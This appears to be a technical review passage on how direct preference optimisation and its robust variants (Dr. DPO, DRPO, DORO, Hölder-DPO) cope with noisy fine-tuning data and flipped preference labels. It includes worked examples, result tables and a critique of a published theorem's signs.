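Wu and colleagues tested the effect of noisy fine-tuning on two datasets, with the comparisons for DPO held fixed.

The IMDb film-review experiment used GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI language model, with SiEBERT as the sentiment classifier. Good fine-tuning targets came from a version of GPT-2-large that had already learned the task, and bad ones came from the original version. A noise ratio of 20% means one target in five came from the original. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy that started from good data earned clearly more reward at the same KL divergence than the one that started from bad data. Beyond a divergence of about 10 nats, the two earned similar rewards. When all the targets were bad, $\beta=0.01$ gave better results than $\beta=0.1$.

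In the second test, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH for one epoch, replacing preferred responses with the rejected responses from the same pairs to add noise. They then ran DPO with several values of $\beta$ at each noise level and measured the win rate. The best $\beta$ fell as the share of rejected responses rose.

The two-response example reproduces the IMDb pattern. With a KL limit of 0.04 nats, the better reference policy can raise its probability of giving the good response from 80% to 90%, while the poorer one can raise it only from 40% to 53%. At 0.92 nats or more, both can give the good response every time, so their rewards are equal. KL divergence in such plots measures the distance from each policy's own starting point, so a policy that starts with a lower reward stays behind until it has moved far enough to catch up.

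The comparison of $\beta$ values on IMDb is also an odd test of noise. A model trained only on samples from its own original version should change little, so the reference policy with 100% noise is close to GPT-2-large without any fine-tuning. The bound gives no finite limit here, because $-\ln(1-e)$ is infinite at $e=1$. The result suggests that a model without useful fine-tuning needs to change more during preference tuning, as most people would expect.

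The HH test is closer to what happens when labels flip, but the noise probably moved the reference policy only a little. Suppose one model writes both responses in every pair and annotators always follow the same ranking. A response that is better than a share $u$ of the model's responses then appears among the preferred ones with relative frequency $2u$ and among the rejected ones with $2(1-u)$. With a share $e$ of targets swapped, the distance from the clean model is

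$$\int_0^1 2u\,\ln\frac{u}{(1-e)u+e(1-u)}\,du.$$

This is 0.13 nats at $e=0.4$, and it reaches only 1 nat when every target is a rejected response. Disagreement between annotators makes it even smaller. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that several models fine-tuned on preferred responses became hardly any better at giving the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one.

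DPO moves a policy much further than 0.51 nats. Wu and colleagues measured a divergence of 8.32 nats for DPO on HH. If the variance of the reward stayed the same, adding even the full 0.51 nats to a radius of that size would lower $\beta$ by only about 3% under their formula. A drop large enough to appear when comparing a few values of $\beta$ probably has another cause. A smaller $\beta$ also makes DPO keep pushing on each pair until the policy has moved further, which may help any weak starting model.

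The experiments therefore support trying a smaller $\beta$ after poor fine-tuning, but they don't show that DPO is especially robust to noise. A better test would compare two reference policies of equal quality, one weakened by bad targets and the other by too little training. If both had the same best $\beta$, the best $\beta$ would depend on the quality of the reference policy rather than the noise in its data.

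### The best beta without added noise

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) came close to running the other half of that test by changing the reference policy without adding noise. They tuned Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B on UltraFeedback and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The scores correct for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

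The reference policy is usually the starting model. Liu and colleagues also tried two stronger models as the reference, tuning the same model each time.

| Tuned model | Reference policy | Reference policy's own score | Best $\beta$ | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Itself | 7.57 | 0.01 | 16.25 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 1.0 | 20.25 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 0.01 | 15.37 |
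| Tulu-2-7B | Itself | 8.50 | 0.02 | 10.46 |
| Tulu-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 1.0 | 7.85 |
| Tulu-2-7B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 1.0 | 11.17 |

When Mistral-7B's reference policy was changed from itself to a stronger related model, the best $\beta$ rose a hundredfold on the same training data. A simpler explanation than noise is that a policy should stay closer to its reference when the reference is better. Treating $\beta$ as a measure of noise would imply that the ordinary fine-tuned model was extremely noisy.

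Llama-3-70B-Instruct is an exception to that rule. It was the strongest reference policy, yet Mistral-7B did best with it at $\beta=0.01$. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference policy helps only if it is similar enough to the model being trained. Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 share a base model. Tulu-2-7B, which comes from the Llama family, fell below its original score of 8.50 when trained with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference policy. The best $\beta$ thus depends on how similar the two models are as well as on the quality of the reference.

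Lowering $\beta$ too far also harmed the models. At $\beta=0.005$, with each model as its own reference policy, Mistral-7B's score fell to 12.36 and Tulu-2-7B stopped producing usable text. A small $\beta$ allowed extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens, the word fragments that language models write. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, so answers grew longer. Limiting the divergence of whole responses does little to prevent this, and the bound above, which assumes that training finds the exact optimum, does not account for it.

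Removing the reference policy didn't help either. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with a version of the loss that uses only the policy's probabilities. The model scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO at its best $\beta$, and its answers were about twice as long.

### Pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly

A reference policy can also fail on particular pairs by giving the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. DPO should be able to correct this. Chen and colleagues show that with a perfect optimum, the odds of the preferred response after tuning are

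$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of people who prefer it. If $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, tuning adds 22 to the log-odds, enough to overcome a reference policy that thinks the rejected response a billion times more likely.

Real training falls well short of this optimum. On a set of comparisons from AlpacaFarm, Chen and colleagues found that four popular tuned models gave the preferred response the higher probability only 40% to 42% of the time. The formula predicts 93% to 99% for typical values of $\beta$. Part of the shortfall arises because raw probabilities favour short responses, while preferred responses tend to be longer. But after adjusting for length, the models still reached only 53% or 54%. Under the guarantee for a noisy reference policy, a policy as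 good as the clean model exists inside the ball, but these results suggest that DPO may not find it.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trace part of the problem to DPO's fading gradient. DPO compares the policy's margin, which is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, with the reference policy's margin. If the reference margin is −3, the policy has improved it to −1, and $\beta=1$, the policy still favours the rejected response, but the strength of the gradient has already fallen to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a loss that has no reference policy, it would be 0.73. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) similarly argues that a reference policy that misranks a pair makes the ranking much harder to reverse.

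Better reference policies reduce the problem only slightly. Yuan and colleagues measured margins on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B. Even the best, which had been preference-tuned, favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. Their method, HyPO, replaces any negative reference margin with zero, so DPO keeps raising the policy's margin until the policy itself ranks the pair correctly. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two general instruction-following benchmarks.

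HyPO treats every disagreement between the label and the reference policy as an error in the reference policy, but with noisy labels, the label may be wrong. If the label is flipped and the reference policy correctly favours the other response by a margin of 3, DPO starts with a gradient strength of 0.5 at $\beta=1$, while HyPO starts with 0.95. HyPO therefore suits settings with good labels and a poor reference policy, which Wu and colleagues created in their experiments.

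*Pre-DPO* (2025) uses a model already trained on preferences as the reference policy. In its tests, this guiding model worked better when it had been trained on the same half of the dataset as the policy. If some labels are flipped, this overlap could be a disadvantage, because the guiding model would have learned the same errors and would seem to confirm them.

### When the same flips reach both stages

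Wu and colleagues held the comparisons fixed, which excluded the case in which flipped labels corrupt both the reference policy and the reward. We can use Chen and colleagues' formula to work out what would happen in that case. Suppose there are only two possible responses, 90% of people prefer the good one, and the reference policy imitates the preferred responses. The table gives the probability of the good response after tuning. The flip rate of 60% represents a type of pair on which annotators are usually wrong.

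| Where labels flip | 20% flipped, $\beta=1$ | 20% flipped, $\beta=0.5$ | 60% flipped, $\beta=1$ | 60% flipped, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuning data only | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.983 |
| Comparisons only | 0.962 | 0.986 | 0.867 | 0.825 |
| Both | 0.890 | 0.958 | 0.344 | 0.275 |

When only the fine-tuning data are wrong, lowering $\beta$ helps at either flip rate, because a correct reward overrides the reference policy. With random flips at 20%, it helps in every case, since most labels are still correct. But when annotators are usually wrong, a smaller $\beta$ makes an already poor policy worse. The divergence ball around the noisy reference policy still contains the clean model, but optimising the reward moves the policy away from it.

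Developers can't tell which column applies to them just from having a weak reference policy. If they fine-tuned it on the preferred responses and suspect the labels are noisy, they have reason to doubt the reward as well. The advice to lower $\beta$ is safest when the fine-tuning data came from another source.

A weak reference policy can also make the comparisons less useful even when every label is correct, because in the usual pipeline it writes the responses that people compare. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, find that more frequent high-quality responses strengthen DPO's gradient and make learning more effective. A noisy model that rarely writes good responses would give annotators few to choose. Wu and colleagues use fixed comparisons, which also exclude this effect, so their experiments may understate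 the harm noisy fine-tuning does in practice.

### Doubly robust alignment

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to protect tuning against errors in either the reference policy or the preference model. They borrow the idea from medical statistics, where researchers estimate the effect of a treatment by modelling both who receives it and how patients respond. With enough data, the estimate is accurate if either model is right.

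DRPO estimates how often people would prefer the tuned policy's responses to the reference policy's. It starts with the predictions of a preference model, $\hat g$, and corrects them using the recorded labels. If $\hat g$ gives a response a 60% chance of winning and the annotator chooses it, the prediction was 0.4 too low. DRPO weights this error by $\pi/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which measures how much more often the tuned policy writes that response than the reference policy does. If the preference model is right, the weighted errors average to zero even when the weights are wrong, and if it is wrong, the correction still makes up for its errors as long as the weights are right.

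A wrong reference policy means something different here than it does in Wu and colleagues' work. For DRPO, the reference policy is right if it matches the model that wrote the responses in the dataset, however bad those responses are. Noise in the fine-tuning data affects DRPO only if it makes the reference policy differ from that model, as it probably did in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

Xu and colleagues compare upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best policy, assuming the Bradley-Terry model holds. The bound for PPO grows with the error in the reward, and the bound for DPO grows with the error in the reference policy. DRPO's bound grows with the product of the two, so errors of 0.2 and 0.3 contribute 0.06. This advantage disappears if either error is large. The reference error is based on a ratio of probabilities for whole responses, so small mistakes on each token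 compound. Overstating the probability of each token by 1% in a 200-token response makes the ratio 7.3, which is an error of 6.3. With a reward error of 0.3, the product is 1.9, which is worse than the 0.3 in PPO's bound. In practice, Xu and colleagues cap very large weights.

An experiment on IMDb tested the estimate itself by replacing the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model that had no fine-tuning, or both. Over 500 simulations, the estimate was far less accurate when both were wrong, and it barely improved beyond 800 comparisons. When either one was right, the error fell substantially as data accumulated.

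The tuning test used summaries of Reddit posts and a reference policy trained on only a filtered part of the data. GPT-4o preferred DRPO's summaries to rDPO's 65.0% of the time and to Dr. DPO's 72.5% of the time. Of the seven DPO variants tested, ORPO came closest to DRPO, which beat it 57.5% of the time. ORPO and CPO both work without a reference policy, but CPO lost to DRPO 90% of the time, so the evidence that the reference policy hurt the other methods is mixed. The experiment included no run with a correct reference policy, so its results don't establish how much of DRPO's lead comes from tolerating a wrong one.

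Double robustness doesn't protect against wrong labels, because the correction assumes that every recorded label is correct. But random flips do less harm than under the Bradley-Terry loss. They move each preference probability, and therefore the average preference that DRPO maximises, towards one half. If the flip rate $e$ is below one half, the ranking of policies stays the same and the only effect is to multiply $\beta$ by $1/(1-2e)$, which is 1.67 when $e$ is 20%. If $e$ is above one half, the ranking reverses, as it does for DPO.

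DRPO can also keep flipped labels from affecting the reference policy. When the model that wrote the responses is unknown, Xu and colleagues propose estimating it by fine-tuning on both responses in each pair. A flip only changes which response counts as preferred, so the fine-tuning data stay the same. However, the resulting reference policy imitates rejected responses as often as preferred ones, so it starts at a lower quality than a model that learned from correct preferred responses alone.

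## Reweighting preference pairs to discount wrong labels

When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the comparisons in the IMDb task, lowering $\beta$ did not fix DPO, so they added a second divergence ball around the preference dataset. Their method, Dr. DPO ("Distributionally Robustifying DPO"), keeps every recorded label but changes how much weight each pair gets.

### The loss and its weights

Let $g$ be the implicit reward gap in favour of the recorded winner, and $h=\log\sigma(g)$ the log-likelihood of the recorded label. DPO minimises the average of $-h$ with equal weight on every pair. Dr. DPO first looks for the reweighted dataset $\mathcal{O}'$, within a set divergence of the actual dataset $\mathcal{O}$, that makes the average log-likelihood highest:

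$$\max_{\mathcal{O}'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{O}'}[h]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_\phi(\mathcal{O}',\mathcal{O})\le\eta'.$$

This is the RM-DRO problem with pairs in place of responses and $h$ in place of the reward, so the solution has the same exponential form. With KL divergence and a multiplier $\beta'$ for the radius $\eta'$, each pair gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\exp(h/\beta')}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{O}}[\exp(h/\beta')]},$$

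and the policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{O}}\big[\exp(h/\beta')\big].$$

In practice, developers choose a second temperature, $\beta'$, and never compute the radius. A very large $\beta'$ makes the weights equal, which reduces the method to DPO. Wu and colleagues recommend $\beta' = 1$ as the default.

At the default $\beta'=1$, the loss is $-\log\mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)]$, because $\exp(h)$ equals $\sigma(g)$, the probability the policy assigns to the recorded label. Dr. DPO therefore maximises the average probability of the labels, whereas DPO maximises their average log-probability. The difference is greatest for labels to which the policy assigns very low probability. If a label's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, its log loss in DPO rises by 4.6, but the probability that Dr. DPO averages falls by only 0.099.

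The change takes one line of code. If `losses` holds the DPO loss of each pair in a batch and `b` is $\beta'$, the two versions are:

```
loss = losses.mean()                                # DPO
loss = -b * torch.log(torch.exp(-losses/b).mean())  # Dr. DPO
```

The code averages over a batch rather than the whole dataset, so a pair's weight depends on the other pairs in its batch. With one pair per batch, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and the method becomes DPO.

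### Which pairs gain weight

Wu and colleagues illustrate the weights with two pairs. The correctly labelled pair has a log-likelihood of $-0.1$, which means the policy gives its label a probability of 0.90. The flipped pair has a log-likelihood of $-1.0$, or a probability of 0.37. At $\beta'=0.1$, their weights are about 2 and 0. Standard DRO maximises the loss instead, so it replaces $h$ with $-h$ in the exponent, which swaps the two weights.

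| $\beta'$ | Dr. DPO weights | Weighted average loss | Standard DRO weights | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 and 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 and 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 and 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 and 1.72 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.42 and 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.58 and 1.42 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.22 and 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.78 and 1.22 | 0.65 |

With equal weights, the average loss is 0.55. Dr. DPO's reweighting always lowers this loss, whereas standard DRO's always raises it, so Dr. DPO's weights are favourable. Wu and colleagues nevertheless say their weights also qualify as a worst-case distribution, because the weighted sum of log-likelihoods rises from $-1.1$ to $-0.2$. But a higher log-likelihood means a lower loss, so this rise is evidence against their claim.

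Reweighting in the favourable direction makes sense when some labels are wrong. The bound for a noisy reference policy also applies to the dataset: removing a share $e$ of wrong pairs requires a KL divergence of at most $-\ln(1-e)$, so a ball of modest size contains the dataset without those pairs. But the most favourable distribution in the ball may differ from this dataset, because it gives more weight to the pairs that best fit the current policy, whether or not their labels are right.

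### Outliers in standard DRO

Standard DRO was already known to handle bad labels poorly. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied DRO as a way to make classifiers work for every subgroup of a population when nobody knows which subgroup each example belongs to. DRO gives extra weight to examples with high losses, which can help a neglected subgroup, but mislabelled examples receive that weight too.

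They tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. They trained a small neural network in the ordinary way and with two kinds of DRO: conditional value at risk (CVaR), which trains on the worst-fitting share of the data, and a version that uses a chi-squared ball. On the original data, both DRO models were less accurate than the ordinary one, and their accuracy fluctuated widely during training.

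Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under ordinary training, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. DRO became accurate and stable on the remaining data. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods again became much less accurate and less stable. The flips are more convincing evidence than the removals, because removing high-loss examples may also remove hard examples with correct labels.

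Their remedy, DORO, combines the two directions. In each batch it discards the share $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses, then applies DRO to the rest. For example, a batch of ten pairs might have losses of 0.31 on eight, 1.31 on a hard but correct pair, and 3.05 on a mislabelled one. With $\epsilon=0.1$, DORO drops the mislabelled pair and gives extra weight to the hard one. Dr. DPO takes only the favourable step, so it reduces the weight of both. DORO depends on wrong labels having the highest losses. If the hard pair had the higher loss, DORO would drop it and give extra weight to the mislabelled one.

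*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes this filtering as an additional "optimistic" layer and adds one to its own version of DRO. Kuhn and colleagues similarly link the favourable direction to robust statistics. However, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), DORO's algorithm has no formal guarantee of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

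### The cost to hard pairs

Dr. DPO cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct label that the policy has yet to learn. Suppose the average label has a probability of 0.6 under the policy, and a correct label on a rare medical question has a probability of 0.1. In DPO, the gradient of this label's loss with respect to the reward gap has magnitude 0.9. Dr. DPO at $\beta'=1$ gives the label a weight of $0.1/0.6 \approx 0.17$, which reduces the magnitude to 0.15. A wrong label with a probability of 0.1 would have the same weight and gradient magnitude.

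The weights also don't distinguish between pairs when training starts, because the policy is identical to the reference policy and every reward gap is zero. Every pair has a weight of one, so the first update is the same as in DPO. The weights begin to differ only as the policy learns patterns that most labels share, and a wrong label that fits those patterns gains weight. If annotators reliably prefer fluent but wrong answers to clumsy but correct ones, Dr. DPO will give less weight to the correct labels.

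Pairs without a clear winner are also a problem. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a later correction for noisy preferences, argues that earlier robust methods focus on clean and flipped labels and make too little allowance for pairs that carry no information about preference. With Dr. DPO's default setting, the gradient is largest when the gap is zero, so two equally good responses get no special discount. The two possible labels for such a pair would cancel out on average, but most datasets contain only one of them.

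### The sign in Theorem 4.2

Wu and colleagues support Dr. DPO with their Theorem 4.2, which concerns an "ideal" dataset $\mathcal{O}'$ that ranks every pair correctly and lies within the ball. The theorem states that, with high probability, the loss on this dataset is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a margin for sampling error. If that were true, a low Dr. DPO loss would guarantee a low loss on correct labels.

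The proof starts by defining the loss on $\mathcal{O}'$ as $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{O}'}[h]$, but $h$ is the log-likelihood, so the loss is $-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{O}'}[h]$. The proof then bounds $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{O}'}[h]$ from above by $\beta'\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{O}}[\exp(h/\beta')]$ and calls this the Dr. DPO loss, although the loss they train with has a minus sign in front. With the signs restored, and with a term for the radius that the proof omits, the inequality becomes

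$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{O}'}[h]\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}-\beta'\eta'.$$

The result is therefore a lower bound on the loss, and a low Dr. DPO loss does not guarantee a low loss on the ideal dataset. For the toy pairs at $\beta'=0.1$, the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17, but the original dataset with equal weights, which lies in the ball, has a loss of 0.55.

The sampling margin has the same problem. It is proportional to the largest possible value of $h$, which cannot exceed zero, so the margin is zero or negative. Both parts make sense if $h$ is the loss throughout. The theorem then gives the usual guarantee for standard DRO, whose loss is $\beta'\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{O}}[\exp(-h/\beta')]$ and which gives more weight, not less, to pairs with higher loss. The derivation of the weights contains a similar slip. The Lagrangian adds the divergence term to the quantity being maximised, but the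 weights that Wu and colleagues report require subtracting it.

### Why the default tolerates random flips

A better argument for Dr. DPO follows from the form of its loss at $\beta'=1$. A flip turns the probability of a label from $\sigma(g)$ into $1-\sigma(g)$. If labels flip at random at rate $e$, the average probability of the noisy labels is

$$(1-e)\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)]+e\,\big(1-\mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)]\big)=(1-2e)\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)]+e,$$

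where the averages on both sides are over the clean labels. While $e$ is below one half, the policy with the highest average probability on clean labels also has the highest on noisy ones. With unlimited data, random flips therefore don't change the optimum, and developers don't need to know the flip rate, as they do for rDPO. The log loss lacks this property because $\log\sigma(g)+\log\sigma(-g)$ depends on $g$.

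The price is that Dr. DPO gets the strength of preferences wrong even on clean data. For a pair whose recorded label favours one response with probability $\tilde p$, a flexible policy fits the gap

$$g=\frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}\log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}\qquad\text{for }\beta'>1.$$

The next table shows the result for a pair that people decide the same way 90% of the time, where the correct gap is 2.20.

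| $\beta'$ | Fitted gap, clean labels | Fitted gap, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (DPO) | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 2.93 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 2.09 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

At $\beta'=2$, the exaggeration happens to cancel most of the shrinkage that 20% noise causes. At $\beta'=1$, the loss keeps widening the gap on any pair with even a slight majority, and only the length of training and the limits of the model stop it. Below $\beta'=1$, the outcome can also depend on where the policy starts. For example, at $\beta'=0.5$ and a noisy preference of 0.74, a policy that gives the majority's choice a probability below 0.26 will lower that probability further.

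The tolerance also holds on average. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves only a fifth of the original signal, so Dr. DPO should still lose accuracy on a dataset of ordinary size.

### Results on HH and other tasks

Wu and colleagues flipped between 0% and 40% of the training labels in HH, then trained Pythia-2.8B on it with $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta'=1$. The first five columns are preference accuracies, and the last two are win rates.

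| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Win rate, 0% | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 62.27 | 61.28 | 58.54 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.72 | 62.53 | 60.56 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 65.38 | 64.19 | 62.65 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy at every noise level, but most of its lead over DPO is present without added noise. The lead is 2.6 points at a flip rate of 0% and 3.6 points at 40%. Between those two rates, DPO loses 8.4 points, Dr. DPO 7.4 and rDPO 7.3, so by this measure rDPO resists the added flips as well as Dr. DPO does. Dr. DPO looks somewhat better when accuracy is measured as a margin over the 50% expected from guessing. At a flip rate of 40%, it keeps 54% of its original margin, compared with 49% for rDPO and 38% for DPO.

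Wu and colleagues attribute Dr. DPO's lead at 0% added noise to wrong labels already in HH, and note that rDPO also did best on this dataset with an assumed flip rate of 0.1. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of wrong labels from other effects of the new loss, such as its tendency to exaggerate gaps. An untuned $\beta$ is a less likely explanation, because Dr. DPO beat DPO at every $\beta$ they tried. Dr. DPO also stayed at least as close to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 7.96 at 40% noise, compared with 8.32 for DPO.

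The win rates are harder to explain, because flipping 40% of the labels raised Dr. DPO's win rate by 5 points while its accuracy fell by 7. Wrong labels are unlikely to have taught the model to write better. The win rate also rose in a second comparison at temperature 0.7, from 53.62% to 56.71%, so randomness in one round of judging probably doesn't fully explain the rise. The judge may favour some property of the text, such as length or tone, that the noisy labels happened to change. Each win rate is a single figure without an interval, and Dr. DPO's 12.7-point lead over DPO at 40% noise is weak evidence until someone explains the rise.

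Dr. DPO's advantage was smaller when the data had other faults. When Wu and colleagues masked or replaced 5% to 15% of the tokens in HH, its lead in accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 points. This fits a method that discounts wrong labels, since damaging the text doesn't necessarily reverse the preference.

With Llama-2-13B as the policy, the win rates were 63.67% for Dr. DPO, 60.54% for rDPO, 59.05% for DPO and 53.52% for conservative DPO. Differences were far larger on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, again without added flips:

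| Sampling temperature | DPO | Dr. DPO | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.1% | 62.4% | 17.3 |
| 0.25 | 46.7% | 67.3% | 20.6 |
| 0.5 | 46.7% | 71.3% | 24.6 |
| 0.75 | 39.5% | 63.9% | 24.4 |
| 1 | 21.3% | 27.8% | 6.5 |

The lead of 17 to 25 points on TL;DR at the first four temperatures is several times the lead on HH. Wrong labels alone could explain the larger lead only if TL;DR were much noisier than HH or its noise did much more harm. Wu and colleagues used the same $\beta$ and learning rate for both methods, and these values may have suited DPO badly.

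### Does Dr. DPO ignore extreme flips?

The influence function, a standard tool in robust statistics, measures how fast the fitted parameters change as a small share of bad data enters the dataset. A method is "redescending" if this influence falls back to zero as the bad data become more extreme. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, claim that no earlier variant of DPO, including Dr. DPO, has this property.

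The claim is right for DPO, because a strongly contradicted label keeps nearly all its influence. For Dr. DPO, whether it holds depends on the denominator of the weight $w$. In Fujisawa and colleagues' gradient formula, the denominator is an average over the whole dataset. As a flipped label's probability approaches zero, the numerator vanishes but this average does not, so the weight and the influence both go to zero. Their proof instead averages over only the flipped pairs. The denominator then shrinks along with the numerator, so the average weight of the flipped pairs stays at one and their influence appears to remain.

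Dr. DPO is therefore redescending at any finite $\beta'$ with the denominator from the gradient formula. The replacement would be accurate only for a batch of only flipped pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues used batches of four in one experiment, and at a flip rate of 40%, about one such batch in 39 contains only flipped pairs.

Their own method, Hölder-DPO, swaps the KL divergence behind the DPO loss for one that is less sensitive to contamination. With a parameter $\gamma$, the loss they train with is

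$$-(1+\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)^\gamma]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)^{1+\gamma}].$$

The first term is closely related to Dr. DPO, which maximises the average of $\sigma(g)^{1/\beta'}$, so $\gamma$ corresponds to $1/\beta'$. At the default of $\gamma=2$, the loss is minus the average of $3\sigma(g)^2-2\sigma(g)^3$. The quantity being averaged and its value after a label flip always sum to one, so Hölder-DPO tolerates random flips for the same reason as Dr. DPO at $\beta'=1$.

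The similarity is visible in how strongly one pair affects the reward gap under each method. The comparison uses an assumed flip rate of 0.2 for rDPO, $\lambda=0.8$ for R3M, and an average label probability of 0.6 for Dr. DPO. Only the pattern within a row matters, since the learning rate can rescale the whole row.

| Probability of the recorded label | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
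| DPO | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| R3M | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma=2$ | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

DPO, rDPO and R3M all let a label that the model strongly contradicts keep most or all of its influence on training. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO discard such a label, and Hölder-DPO does so at a lower level of contradiction.

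### Tests by other groups

Fujisawa and colleagues compared the methods on OASST1, a multilingual dataset of conversations, after flipping 40% of the training labels. The table gives win rates.

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Dr. DPO again beat DPO and rDPO, but it led DPO by only about two points, compared with 12.7 on HH at the same flip rate. Hölder-DPO did better still and also led in their tests on IMDb and a cleaned version of HH. They took the baselines' settings from software defaults and earlier papers. Since Wu and colleagues found that the best $\beta'$ falls as noise rises, tuning might have narrowed the gap.

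Two papers on DPO-PRO, Kim and colleagues' method that puts a ball around each label, also include Dr. DPO as a baseline. In a public health task where Llama-3-8B writes reward functions, Kim and colleagues found that plain DPO beat the robust methods when they added no noise. Dr. DPO did lead on unflipped HH, but the two results would be consistent if that lead came from errors already in HH. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) reports a similar pattern on UltraFeedback, where DPO-PRO tended to trail DPO and Dr. DPO when noise was low and improved relative to them as noise increased. All these comparisons come from groups promoting a rival method, so they may understate how well Dr. DPO performs when well tuned.

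### When a discarded label is right

Hölder-DPO also estimates how many labels are wrong and identifies which ones are most likely to be. It estimated that about 25% of the labels in HH were wrong, which is between earlier estimates of 1.2% and 39.0%. This figure is uncertain because it depends on $\gamma$. On IMDb with 40% of labels flipped, the estimate ranged from 24% at $\gamma=2$ to 44% at $\gamma=8$, although the estimates on the cleaned version of HH were nearly perfect.

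Removing the suspect pairs from HH raised the win rate of every method Fujisawa and colleagues tried. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. But the examples they print raise doubts about what the filter removed. In one, a user asks where to hide a camera or tracker among another person's things. Both responses answer the question, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count this as a flipped label because the other response is more helpful. However, HH also contains harmlessness judgments, and the annotator was right by that standard.

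They acknowledge a broader version of this problem, which is that their definition of robustness treats the majority's view as the truth and departures from it as noise. They consider this reasonable for following instructions or avoiding toxic language but potentially harmful in matters of opinion. For those cases they recommend distributionally robust methods that protect under-represented groups by giving more weight to the people a model serves worst.

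## Training against the worst shift in the preference data

To protect the people or prompts that a model serves worst, the learner has to give the most weight to the comparisons it fits badly, as in the standard DRO problem, whereas Dr. DPO gives those comparisons less weight. Some of them fit badly because their labels are wrong. The methods differ mainly in whether the adversary can change the mix of comparisons in the dataset, the label on each pair, or the weight of each passage within a response.

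### A reward model for unfamiliar prompts

Mandal and colleagues fit the reward model to the worst distribution within total variation distance $\rho$ of the preference data. They are concerned that users will send different prompts from the ones developers trained on. They do not try to correct wrong labels, and their main experiments add no label noise.

Finding the worst distribution over the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so they find it within each minibatch:

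1. Draw $n$ comparisons and compute the log loss of each.
2. Choose the weights that make the weighted loss highest, within total variation distance $\rho$ of equal weights.
3. Update the reward model on the weighted loss.

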